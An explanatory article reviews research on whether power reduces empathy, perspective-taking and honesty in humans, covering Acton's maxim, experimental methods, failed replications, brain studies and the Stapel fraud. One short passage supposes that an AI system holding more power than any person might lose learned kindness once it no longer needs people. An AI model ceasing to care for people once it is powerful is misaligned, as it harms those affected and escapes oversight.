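# Effects of power on empathy, perspective-taking and ethical conduct in humans

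## What is power, and how is its effect on people measured?

The best-known statement that power corrupts comes from the English historian Lord Acton, who wrote to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and fellow historian, on 5 April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since studied whether people who gain power pay less attention to others, feel less for them and break rules more readily, and, if so, whether the power is the cause.

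Acton was writing about a narrower subject, how historians should judge popes and kings. He had unfavourably reviewed Creighton's book on the papacy in a historical journal that Creighton edited. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton published the review and complained to Acton privately. In his reply, preserved in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), Acton objected that Creighton had been too lenient with the popes who founded and ran the medieval Inquisition. He thought they disagreed even more about the principle for judging people in authority. He refused to presume that rulers did no wrong. Any presumption should be against them, he wrote, and should increase with their power, because the law had seldom held such people to account and the historian's judgment had to take its place.

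Acton added that "great men are almost always bad men", even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. Bad people may rise to high office, and high office may also corrupt whoever holds it. Much of the later research is an attempt to separate these two possibilities. Acton listed rulers and reformers he thought wicked, among them Henry VIII, Philip II and Louis XIV, but his list couldn't show how the same men would have behaved without power.

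Creighton replied four days later. He granted that power had sorely tempted the men he wrote about, but he asked for allowances, since a pope or king acts for an institution and the forces behind him largely determine what he does. He thought rulers' morality was almost always lower than that of ordinary people, though they generally could not sink below a certain point with impunity. His account explains rulers' conduct more by incentives than by character. The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text hosted by the online library Eliohs, later argued that if power does corrupt, the maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him.

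### Power, status and the feeling of power

Most psychologists define power much as Magee and Galinsky (2008) do in *Social Hierarchy*, as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. The resources can be pleasant or unpleasant, so a manager can have power by deciding who gets bonuses or who works night shifts. The other person must value the resource, so choosing the staff for a prestigious project gives a manager power only over employees who want to join it. Control is asymmetric when one person needs the other more. A manager has less power over an employee who can easily get the same thing elsewhere, and an employee who is the only person who understands the computer system has some power over the manager.

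Some researchers consider this definition too narrow. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, object that a charismatic leader can move followers without controlling anything they need, and instead define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, treat control over resources as only one dimension of power, alongside the ability to keep issues off the public agenda and the ability to shape what people regard as natural. These objections are fair when the subject is power in society at large. For studying what power does to the person who has it, though, control over things other people care about is the easiest form to create in a laboratory and to recognise outside one.

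Status is the respect other people grant. To illustrate how it differs from power, Wasiel, Górski and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Connection Between Position-Based Power and Social Status across Seventy Cultures*, give the example of an unpopular manager who can easily dismiss subordinates and an esteemed professor who has little direct power over students. They surveyed 18,096 people and found that respondents in most regions tended to give more respect to powerholders they saw as more powerful. They did not find this link in post-Soviet countries or in the rich Western countries where psychologists have done most of their experiments. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with fairer treatment of others and power with less fair treatment, so a study that mixes the two may find no effect because they cancel out.

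Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* summarises a theory by the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, in which authority is power that derives from an institutional role and dominance is behaviour aimed at getting power. Wealth gives people power over others who need the money, but it also buys independence, which is different from power. A lottery winner who moves to a remote island has a great deal of freedom but controls nobody. Power does not require wealth either, since a prison guard on a modest wage controls much of what happens to prisoners.

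Researchers also distinguish structural power, the actual control over others that comes with a position, from the sense of power, the feeling of being able to influence others. According to *The Relationship between Power, Sense of Power, and Cognitive Flexibility*, people whom an organisation has given explicit power may not feel powerful, and under some conditions the feeling predicts their behaviour better than the position does. Many of the best-known experiments changed only participants' sense of power.

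### Kinds of empathy

"Empathy" covers several abilities and feelings that are easy to confuse. Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Empathic concern, which many researchers call compassion, is feeling for someone in need or distress. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, distinguishes it from empathy in the strict sense, which is sharing another person's feelings, as when one person's pain makes another wince. Empathic accuracy is how correctly a person identifies another's thoughts or emotions.

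Suppose a man whose car was stolen goes to buy a used one. The salesman notices that the man is afraid of losing his job if he cannot drive to work on Monday, and raises the price. The salesman has read him accurately but feels no concern for him. The man's brother, who has come along, feels sorry for him, tries hard to imagine his state of mind, and concludes that he misses the old car. The brother feels concern and takes the man's perspective, but misreads him.

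Research supports the distinctions. Singer reports no significant correlation between how strongly people share others' feelings and how well they work out others' thoughts. People with psychopathy can understand other minds but tend to share feelings less. Trying to take another person's perspective does not reliably improve accuracy either. In 25 experiments reported in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told some participants to put themselves in another person's shoes, then tested how well they could recognise emotions, spot lies or predict a spouse's preferences. The instruction gave no consistent benefit and, if anything, made people slightly less accurate, although about two thirds of the people who read descriptions of such tests expected it to help. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

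Researchers usually measure empathic accuracy with a method that the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed. They film someone in conversation, then play the film back to that person, stopping at set points to ask what he or she was thinking or feeling. Other participants watch the film and guess the answers at the same points, and independent coders rate how closely the guesses match. In another method, the filmed person and the observer each move a slider to show how good or bad the filmed person felt from moment to moment. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that used both methods on the same people and found their scores uncorrelated. Two experiments on power and "empathic accuracy" may therefore be measuring different things. Hodges and colleagues also argue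 that what people do with accurate knowledge depends on why they wanted it, and cite an early experiment in which participants read people they found attractive more accurately than others.

### How researchers study power

The most common experimental method is the recall prime. Participants write about a time when they controlled whether another person got something he or she wanted, or were in a position to evaluate that person. A comparison group writes about being in someone else's power, or about what they did yesterday. The experimenter assigns people to groups at random, so the groups should not differ beforehand in ambition or honesty. The method is inexpensive and can show how a heightened sense of power affects people over a few minutes. However, participants gain no real control, and they may guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

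Researchers can go further by assigning roles, making one participant the supervisor and another the employee for the length of a task. Sometimes the supervisor controls a real reward, and sometimes participants only imagine the roles. A subtler method is to seat someone in the boss's chair without mentioning power. Here too, roles are assigned at random, but they last only an hour, and participants can imitate bosses they have seen in films. Bettache and colleagues add that such brief manipulations, usually of Western students, cannot capture what years of advantage do to people.

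Sturm and Antonakis prefer games played for real money. In the dictator game, one participant decides how to divide a sum with another, who has to accept the result. Researchers can vary the decider's power, for instance by changing how many people the decision affects or how many ways of dividing the money are available. They can also tell participants beforehand what most people consider a proper division, then count how often those with more power depart from it. The decisions have real consequences, unlike those in a story about an imaginary boss. However, the sums are usually small, and the players are anonymous strangers who won't meet again, whereas managers have to keep working with the same staff.

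Surveys and observational studies examine people who hold actual power. Researchers can compare managers with their subordinates, or ask people to rate their own power and ask colleagues about their conduct. But people do not get these positions at random, so if managers lie more than clerks, they may have learned to lie on the job, or liars may be better at getting promoted. Self-ratings can also be biased, since people tend to describe themselves in ways that others will approve of.

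Natural experiments partly avoid this problem. Events sometimes distribute power almost by chance, as when a candidate wins an election by a handful of votes. Narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar people, so later differences between them probably come from holding office. Researchers can follow them for years, in situations with real stakes, but only through records such as tax returns or court cases, which seldom show what the winner was thinking. The results also apply to the kind of person who stands in a close election.

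Researchers can study absolute rulers only through historical records, because no experiment can give anyone that much power. These records cover whole lifetimes and crimes on a scale that no laboratory could permit, but they have no control group, and courtiers or enemies wrote many of them. Acton advised historians to trust letters over histories and to rely on a man's own words to incriminate him.

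No single method combines random assignment, real and lasting power, and insight into the powerholder's thinking. A finding is most convincing when it appears across several methods with different weaknesses.

### Reading the numbers

An invented experiment shows how researchers report the size of an effect. A hundred people each receive $10 to divide with a stranger. Fifty of them have just spent half an hour supervising a group, and fifty have not. The supervisors give away $3 on average and the others $4. Within each group the amounts have a standard deviation of $2, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

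d = (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups overlap a lot. If the amounts follow a bell curve, about 31% of the supervisors still give more than the average person in the other group.

A hundred people are only a sample, and another hundred would give a somewhat different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Here it is

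1 ± 1.96 × 2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 1 ± 0.78

or from $0.22 to $1.78, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The data from this one study are compatible with a trivial effect and with a very large one.

A direct replication repeats the study, following the original procedure as closely as possible, preferably with many more people. Suppose a second team tests 500 people in each group and finds a difference of only 10 cents, with an interval from −$0.15 to $0.35. The d is now 0.05. The interval includes zero, so supervising may have no effect, and it excludes anything near the original difference of a dollar. First estimates tend to run high because small studies with striking results get published more easily than small studies without them,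 so the smaller result doesn't mean that the first team did anything wrong.

### Caring and depending

Magee and Galinsky define power partly in terms of dependence. The weaker party relies on the stronger one to gain rewards and avoid punishments more than the stronger party relies on the weaker one. Any change in how powerful people behave could therefore come from needing others less, without any change in how they feel about them. For example, a waiter may be patient with a rude customer because he is a patient man or because he wants the tip, and an onlooker cannot easily tell which while he needs tips. It would be easier to tell if he owned the restaurant and had a queue at the door, because he would depend less on any one customer.

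The central question is whether people treat others well because they care about them or because they depend on them. If dependence is the main reason, power will make their conduct worse without changing their character, but if caring is, they should still behave well after a promotion. Power may also make people care less, which from the outside would look much like the loss of dependence. The dictator game comes closest to separating these explanations because the recipient can do nothing in return, though a player may still share the money out of habit or because an experimenter will see the result.

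AI researchers study this question because AI systems learn much of their behaviour from human writing and judgements, and may come to hold more power than any person has had. If human kindness depends largely on needing other people, a system that learned kindness from humans might lose it once it no longer needed anyone.

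## Does power reduce empathy and perspective-taking?

Psychologists have studied the effects of power on perspective-taking, empathic accuracy and empathic concern separately, and the results differ. The best-known experiments on perspective-taking were small, and larger replications have not reproduced their results. Power has no consistent effect on how accurately people judge others' thoughts and feelings. There is better evidence that people who feel powerful respond with less concern to someone in distress, but much of it comes from questionnaires and from experiments in which participants rated their own feelings.

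### Taking another person's point of view

Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, reported four experiments and a correlational study on whether power makes people less inclined to consider how others see things. In the first experiment, 57 students wrote about either a time they had power or a time they lacked it. The experimenter then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own side, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to an onlooker. Thirty-three percent of the students who had written about having power drew it to read correctly from their own side, compared with 12% of the others. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that the first group was less inclined to adopt someone else's visual perspective spontaneously.

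With groups of that size, the gap is a difference of about six people. The task also measures only what people do without much thought. People who draw the E so that it reads correctly to themselves may still be able to work out how it looks from the front when they have a reason to.

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the task in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. Over all the samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio compares how likely two groups are to do something, and a value of 1 means no difference. In the original experiment it was

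(0.33 / 0.67) / (0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 3.6

The replication rules out an effect of that size, whichever kind of E the odds ratio counts, because inverting the ratio gives an upper limit of 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If 20% of people without power drew the E so that it was readable from their own viewpoint, an odds ratio of 1.8 would raise that to about 31% among people with power. The E experiment therefore provides little support for the claim, but the replication doesn't refute it.

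In another of the 2006 experiments, which has been repeated with a much larger sample, 42 students did the recall prime and then read a story. In the story, the reader and a colleague go to a fancy restaurant recommended by the colleague's friend and have a poor meal. The colleague then emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The reader knows the colleague is being sarcastic, but the friend doesn't know the meal was bad. Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. Those who forgot that the friend didn't know about the bad meal would tend to answer that the friend would notice the sarcasm.

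The students who had recalled having power gave an average sincerity rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 among those who had recalled lacking it (d = 0.77, interval 0.12 to 1.41). In a companion experiment, participants with high power also made less allowance for what other people didn't know.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) reran the restaurant experiment in *Many Labs 3*, which repeated ten studies at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. They mainly wanted to find out whether results depend on when in the semester students take part. They asked the original researchers for their materials and for advice on anything that might affect the outcome, and invited comments on the draft procedure.

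The 2,969 participants gave almost the same answers whichever essay they had written, averaging 3.75 after recalling power and 3.80 after recalling a lack of it (d = 0.03, interval from −0.04 to 0.10). Only one of the 21 samples showed a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, about what one would expect by chance.

If d were 0.77, a randomly chosen participant who had recalled power would give a more self-centred answer than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 71% of the time. If d were 0.10, the top of the new interval, this would happen about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The new interval therefore rules out any effect that would matter in practice, at least for this prime and this story. It also lies entirely below the original interval, whose lower end was 0.12.

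Students who recalled lacking power averaged 4.84 in the first study but 3.80 in the second. Those who recalled having power averaged almost the same in both, 3.74 and 3.75. The original difference therefore depended on unusually considerate answers from about 20 people who had just written about someone having power over them.

Participants in the repeat seem to have been paying attention. In the same sessions, they also did the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down when the word spells a different colour. That slowing appeared in every sample, with an overall d of 0.88. Ebersole and colleagues also found that the effect of power was no larger in people who wrote longer essays about it. A short essay may still be too weak a substitute for power, which would limit what both the repeat and the original experiment can show about managers or ministers.

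### Reading other people's emotions

In another experiment, Galinsky and colleagues asked people to identify the emotions on other people's faces. Participants who had recalled having power did worse than a control group. This result is more informative than the restaurant study's because a control group can show whether power lowers performance or powerlessness raises it. Likewise, in the correlational study, people who scored higher on a measure of power scored lower on a measure of perspective-taking.

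The face test measures how accurately people name emotions, though Galinsky and colleagues thought it suggested an obstacle to experiencing empathy. A salesman can recognize a customer's fear without feeling any concern. A poor score could mean that a person cares less or that they are hurrying.

Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found the opposite, with high-power participants consistently assessing others more accurately than low-power participants. Their four experiments, with 76, 134, 96 and 157 participants, each used a different test of this accuracy. In the first, participants interacted from a position of high or low power. In the second, the researchers used words to bring power or powerlessness to mind without drawing attention to it. The third used a recall prime, much as in the 2006 experiments, and included a control group.

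Two teams used nearly the same writing task and got opposite results. All these samples were small compared with that of Many Labs 3, so neither result is strong enough to refute the other. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of the overall pattern. *Power and Social Information Processing* (Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese) summarises one by Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu (2015), which covered experimentally assigned power, rank in organisations, social class and dominant personality. Overall, people higher on these measures were neither better nor worse at inferring what others felt or what they were like. They were better at remembering information about others, and people of higher social class made more accurate inferences.

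One group of studies in the meta-analysis fits the popular belief that power makes people worse at reading others. When two people talked face to face, the one given the higher position by the experimenter read the other less accurately. But Hall and her co-authors thought that problems with the method put this result in doubt. In a live conversation, a person's score also depends on how openly the other person shows emotion. A boss may score lower than her subordinate only because he hides his irritation and she shows hers. Tests that use the same photographs or films for everyone avoid this problem, and their results don't show that power reduces accuracy.

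The absence of an overall effect is surprising, because psychologists have proposed many reasons to expect one. Schmid Mast and colleagues list several: powerful people rely more on stereotypes, already control what they need, have many subordinates to keep track of, and feel less need for company. But powerful people also have reasons to attend to others. A manager who misreads her staff may fail at her job, and leaders who read emotions well have more satisfied subordinates and get better ratings from their own superiors. Skill at reading people may also help someone get promoted, so finding that managers are perceptive would not show that power made them so.

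Schmid Mast and colleagues argue that the effect of power depends on how people understand it. Those who see their power as a responsibility towards others should read people better than those who see it as an opportunity for themselves. They base this partly on the fourth of the 2009 experiments, in which researchers told participants to identify with an empathic, egoistic or neutral style of leadership. The meta-analysis offers only partial support. People with a responsible kind of dominance were more accurate, while those with an aggressive kind tended to be less accurate, but not to a statistically significant degree. Responsible people may simply be more attentive whether or not they hold power.

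Other work in their review suggests that powerful people attend to what they need to know. People who held power illegitimately, and so had reason to fear losing it, recognised anger in others faster than people who held it legitimately. When their position was secure, powerful people tended to judge others' emotions by their own. On this account, powerful people can read others and do so when their interests require it, which fits the idea that attentiveness depends partly on needing others.

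### Responding to someone in distress

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) studied how people react when another person describes real suffering in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*. They paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex in a laboratory, sat them about two feet apart and recorded their heartbeats. Each student first filled in a questionnaire about power in their relationships, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want." The researchers didn't assign roles or try to change how powerful the students felt.

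Each student then thought of an event from the past five years that had caused great pain. Nearly a third chose a death or serious illness, and others chose break-ups or family conflicts. The partners took turns describing these events for about five minutes each. Afterwards, talkers and listeners rated their own distress. Listeners also rated their compassion and guessed how distressed the talker had felt.

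Among listeners with a low sense of power, an increase of one standard deviation in the talker's distress went with an increase of 0.36 standard deviations in the listener's own distress. Among listeners with a high sense of power, the figure was −0.02, effectively zero. Compassion followed the same pattern, rising by 0.31 standard deviations among the less powerful listeners and showing no reliable change among the more powerful. Two coders who didn't know the hypothesis watched the recordings and rated the stories told to the more powerful listeners as more intense, so milder stories don't explain their weaker response.

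Van Kleef and colleagues tested three explanations for why the powerful listeners felt little distress. These listeners arrived in a better mood, but controlling for mood made no difference to the result. They were also about as good as the other listeners at noticing the talker's distress, though neither group was very accurate. The two groups' guesses correlated with the talkers' own ratings at 0.22 and 0.24, respectively.

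The third explanation was that the powerful listeners were less interested in forming a relationship. They reported less desire to get to know their partner, and the talkers felt less connected to them. When the researchers controlled for this desire, the link between the talker's distress and the response of the less powerful listeners disappeared. Van Kleef and colleagues concluded that motivation was the most plausible explanation. This is reasonable, but they measured the desire only after the conversation, so being moved by a story may have made listeners want to know the talker better.

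The heartbeat recordings are hard to interpret. The researchers measured how much heart rate varied with breathing. This variation tends to increase when people calm themselves, and in the powerful listeners it increased with the talker's distress. Van Kleef and colleagues cautiously suggest that these listeners were shielding themselves from the talker's feelings. If so, they had noticed the distress.

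The study measured empathic concern in a realistic setting, which few others have done. However, as Van Kleef and colleagues acknowledge, something else about people who feel powerful could explain the result. They might, for instance, already have enough friends. Students' sense of power averaged 5.2 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so even a student one standard deviation below average scored above the midpoint. The study therefore compared students who felt very powerful with students who felt moderately powerful. No participant controlled anything that the other person needed.

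Later experiments have assigned power at random. Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reported that across five studies powerful participants showed less empathy for other people's pain, and that personality affected the size of the effect. *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a University of Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes the research in more detail. In the first two studies, participants viewed photographs of a hand receiving a painful injection, and those with a higher sense of power responded with less empathy. In the next two, the researcher randomly assigned people to play a powerful manager or a powerless subordinate before viewing the same photographs. Random assignment removes the concern that powerful people may have more friends. However, participants may still have been acting the part, and they did not have to do anything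 for the stranger in the photographs.

The largest reported effect comes from Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*. In their first experiment, 146 Chinese students completed a recall prime and then rated their current empathy on items such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions." Those who had recalled power averaged 4.14 out of 7 and the others averaged 5.33, a difference of d = 1.45.

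This is an extraordinarily large effect for a short essay. The essays changed how powerful the students said they felt by only d = 0.55. If the sense of power caused the difference in empathy, the effect on empathy would normally be smaller than the effect on the sense of power, because other things also influence how empathic people feel. Writing about being under someone's control may make people feel vulnerable and therefore more sensitive to emotion, whatever it does to their sense of power. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

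Guo and Yun then measured attitudes to violence with an Implicit Association Test, a computer task in which people sort words with two keys. Most people sort faster when words for violence share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words, and the difference in speed gives a score. The students who had recalled power scored 0.99 and the others 1.25, so their automatic reactions to violence were less negative. Both scores are far above zero, so both groups still associated violence with bad things. In a statistical analysis, lower empathy accounted for a little over a third of the difference between the groups, but the experimenters did not vary empathy separately, so they could not show that it was the cause.

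In their second experiment, 178 students searched a grid for hidden words, mostly about power or mostly about powerlessness. The difference in attitudes to violence was smaller (d = 0.41) and absent among students already high in empathic concern. The usual objections to subtle primes apply here too. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so powerlessness could have caused the results. Guo and Yun acknowledge that they relied on one indirect test, observed no behaviour and worked in a single cultural setting. Their results don't show that power makes people violent, or even that it makes them say they approve of violence.

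### What the brain studies measure

Several researchers have looked for the effect of power in brain activity, which participants can't as easily adjust to match what they think an experimenter wants. *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014), the best-known study, concerns motor resonance, the tendency of brain networks that control a person's movements to become active when that person watches someone else move.

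Participants first recalled either having power or lacking it, with a neutral group for comparison. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes how they then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the hand makes a hand muscle twitch. A larger twitch means that this part of the brain was more excitable at that moment. Watching the video increased excitability less in participants who had recalled having power than in those who had recalled lacking it.

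In an interview with the Rubin Museum, Obhi explained that the experiment grew out of research on mimicry. When two people of unequal power interact, the less powerful one tends to copy the other's movements, while the more powerful one copies much less. Weaker motor resonance in powerful people could be part of the reason. But copying someone is different from caring about them. Nobody in the video was suffering, and the researchers did not ask participants to help anyone. A viewer's motor system might respond strongly to a burglar picking a lock without the viewer feeling anything for the homeowner.

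Journalists drew broader conclusions. *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013), a KMUW public radio report, presented the study as evidence that power fundamentally changes how the brain operates. Any change in what a person feels or pays attention to involves some change in the brain, so a difference in brain activity after a few minutes of essay writing doesn't show that the change is deep or lasting. Even so, *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review article, cites the motor resonance study under a heading stating as fact that power decreases empathy and compassion.

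A more direct test is to show people pictures of others in pain. Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, had students in China complete a recall prime and then look at photographs of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical response to each picture. Averaging the responses over many pictures leaves a series of peaks and troughs. Researchers associate the early ones with how the brain handles the image itself, and a late one, 400 to 800 milliseconds after the picture appears, with more deliberate evaluation.

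Painful pictures produced a different response from harmless ones, so the method could detect a reaction to pain. Power did not reliably change that reaction at any stage. It also did not change the students' ratings of how much pain the pictures showed, which averaged 5.94 out of 9 after recalling power and 5.60 after recalling a lack of it. The only hint of an effect was that students who had recalled power had a larger early visual response, but this was equally true for harmless pictures. Ma and colleagues concluded that power sharpens early perception and doesn't directly reduce empathy.

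Even that conclusion is stronger than the data support. The p-value for the early response was 0.06, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The researchers tested four stages, and if those tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 22%. They also changed how they measured the early signals after seeing the data. The lack of an effect on reactions to pain is also weak evidence that none exists, because with only 19 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects (a d of about 0.9 or more).

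In a double-blind experiment from Obhi's laboratory, participants who had recalled having power showed a stronger late electrical response to pictures of pain than to harmless ones, and those who had recalled lacking power did not. This could mean that power made people less callous, but signals like this can't establish how much someone cares. A larger response can also mean that a picture was surprising or relevant to the task, and a person may attend closely to someone's pain to help, out of curiosity or to make it worse.

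Galang and Obhi (2019) used a neutral group to test whether power or powerlessness was responsible for a related difference in brain activity. They recorded activity at the front of the brain while people recalled having power, lacking it or neither. Those who recalled lacking power showed less activity on the left side than the other two groups, which did not differ from each other, so the difference came from recalling powerlessness. This activity has nothing directly to do with empathy, but the result shows that experiments comparing only the powerful with the powerless can't establish which condition caused a difference. If the same is true of empathy, gaining power may simply remove the extra attention that people give to those they depend on.

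## Do people given power cheat and exploit others more?

People who feel little concern for others may still treat them fairly out of principle, habit or fear of getting caught, so we can't infer power's effect on conduct from its effect on empathy. In experiments where leaders divide real money, those with more control generally take more for themselves. There is less evidence that merely feeling powerful makes people dishonest, and in some situations people with little power seem more willing to lie.

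The distinction between structural power and the sense of power is especially important for dishonesty. Recalling a time when one was in charge creates no new opportunity to cheat, so if it makes people cheat more, it must have changed how they think. Leaders who set other people's pay gain new opportunities as well as a sense of power, and they may take more simply because they can.

### Cheating after recalling power

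In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) gave 61 Dutch students a recall prime. About half of them then rolled two ten-sided dice alone and reported the result, a number from 0 to 99, which determined how many tickets they received in a lottery with prizes of up to €100. Nobody could check a roll, but honest reports should average about 50, so the researchers could detect cheating in a group without identifying who cheated. The other students instead rated how acceptable it is for people to claim more travel expenses than they are owed.

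Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = 0.04). In the other task, students who had recalled having power judged padding expenses more harshly, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.08). Lammers and colleagues called the combination hypocrisy, but the two tasks involved different students and different offences, so the experiment didn't show that anyone broke a rule they had just defended.

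Only about 15 people from each power group rolled the dice. The difference in tickets corresponds to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.8, but with groups that small, the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.5. The study also had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because recalling powerlessness made students more honest than usual.

In the other four experiments, participants judged wrongdoing but had no chance to commit it. In one, 88 students recalled having or lacking power, then rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it would be to leave some extra wages off a tax return. Half rated doing it themselves and half rated someone else doing it. Those who recalled having power rated their own tax dodging 7.57 on average and another person's 6.63. Those who recalled lacking power were harder on themselves, rating their own 6.84 and another person's 7.70. The pattern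 was similar when students played a prime minister and judged speeding, and when they searched for hidden words about power and judged keeping a stolen bicycle.

The last experiment asked some students to recall power they felt they had not been entitled to. These students showed the reverse double standard, judging themselves more strictly than others. They rated the acceptability of keeping the bicycle at 3.87 for themselves and 6.00 for someone else, while students who recalled legitimate power gave 6.90 and 5.09. Lammers and colleagues concluded that power produces hypocrisy when people feel they deserve it. That is plausible, but the averages are imprecise with about 13 students in each group, and writing about undeserved power may simply make people feel guilty for a few minutes. The evidence that a sense of power leads to actual cheating still comes from the roughly 30 students who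 rolled dice.

Diederik Stapel, the second author, was later exposed as one of psychology's most prolific fraudsters. According to *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (Callaway, 2011), Stapel would design an experiment with a colleague or student, say that he would collect the data through contacts at other institutions, and return weeks later with an invented data file. The reliability of any paper he co-wrote therefore depends heavily on who collected the data. Joris Lammers, whose doctorate Stapel supervised, told Callaway that he had collected all the data for his dissertation himself, and the investigators did not suspect fraud in it.

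Three universities examined all 137 of Stapel's publications. Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation at Tilburg University, reported that 55 papers were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10. *Retraction of "The Secret Life of Emotions"*, a notice in the journal that published the hypocrisy paper, lists that paper among three of Stapel's articles that the Levelt Committee had cleared after finding no evidence of fraudulent data or practices. The data are therefore probably genuine, but that doesn't make a result from about 30 people reliable.

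### Lying to seem important

Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, argue that having little power increases one kind of dishonesty, self-promotional lying, in which people exaggerate their own competence or achievements. People with little power tend to feel less valued at work, and Li and colleagues expected them to compensate by inflating what they had done.

In Li and colleagues' first study, 230 executives in China imagined giving a speech about five company mergers they had been negotiating. Two were complete and had brought in $14 million. About a third of the executives said they would claim more than two. Those who reported having less power in their real jobs were more likely to do so, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, experience and status. Each one-point drop on the six-point power scale was associated with about 67% higher odds of lying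 about the number of deals and about 41% higher odds of lying about revenue, though the revenue result was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues give the increases as 60% and 71%, but they misread odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.71. A one-point drop in power multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.60 and 1 / 0.71.

The remaining studies randomly assigned people to imagine having or lacking power. In one, 164 doctoral students imagined having either plenty of funding, data and assistants or too little of all three. They then chose how to describe a paper they planned to submit to a journal in two weeks. Forty-three percent of those who imagined being short of resources said they would list the paper as already under review, compared with 28% of those who imagined having plenty.

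In the third study, employees imagined a performance review in which a manager asked whether they had won any contracts. In the scenario, they had nearly secured one but hadn't signed it. Some first read that they led their team and controlled its budget, and others that they had little or no say. Twenty-six percent of those with low power said they would falsely claim to have won the contract, compared with 20% of those with middling power, 15% of those with high power and 20% of those who read nothing about power. The low-power group didn't differ significantly from the group that read nothing about power, so it is unclear whether powerlessness encouraged lying, power discouraged it, or both.

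In a fourth study, Li and colleagues tested whether low self-esteem explained why people with less power were more willing to lie. They asked some employees to write about a value that mattered to them, an exercise meant to restore self-esteem. Among employees who did not do the exercise, those in the low-power role rated themselves more likely to lie than those in the high-power role, averaging 2.28 against 1.65 on a six-point scale. Among those who did, the averages were 1.91 and 1.81. The smaller gap supports the self-esteem explanation, but the same pattern did not appear when participants had to choose between lying and telling the truth.

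Participants in these studies only predicted what they would do, and some people who say on a questionnaire that they would lie to a manager would lose their nerve in person. Still, the results complicate the idea that needing others makes people behave well, because employees who depend on a manager's good opinion have a reason to deceive as well as a reason to be considerate. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Dubois and others in which people with more power were more willing to act unethically to benefit themselves, and people with less power were more willing to do so to benefit someone else.

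### Supervisors with formal powers

In a 1972 experiment called *Does Power Corrupt?*, the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students act as supervisors in a simulated task. He gave half of them formal control over a worker, telling them they could give raises, deduct pay or transfer the worker. The others could rely only on persuasion. MacLellan (2013) recounts the procedure and results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*.

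The supervisors with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16%). The supervisors without such powers always used persuasion, but they had no alternative. Offering a raise also isn't an abuse of power, so this result mainly shows that people use the powers they have.

Supervisors with formal powers rated their workers' ability and value to the company lower than supervisors without them did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower they rated that worker. Supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely to put a worker's effort down to the worker's own motivation. Kipnis also asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke. Seventy-nine percent of those without formal powers said yes, compared with 35% of those with them, a difference of about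 six people.

Kipnis's results could reflect growing contempt or just reasonable guesswork. A supervisor who has threatened to cut someone's pay can't tell whether that person would have worked hard anyway. Either way, a supervisor who believes staff work only because he makes them is likely to keep controlling them closely.

MacLellan repeated the experiment as a pilot study for an undergraduate thesis and didn't find the same pattern. Supervisors with formal powers used them in only one of 16 attempts, and the two groups did not obviously differ in how they rated their workers. MacLellan suggests that open use of power has become less acceptable among managers since 1972, but with so few attempts, chance is an equally good explanation.

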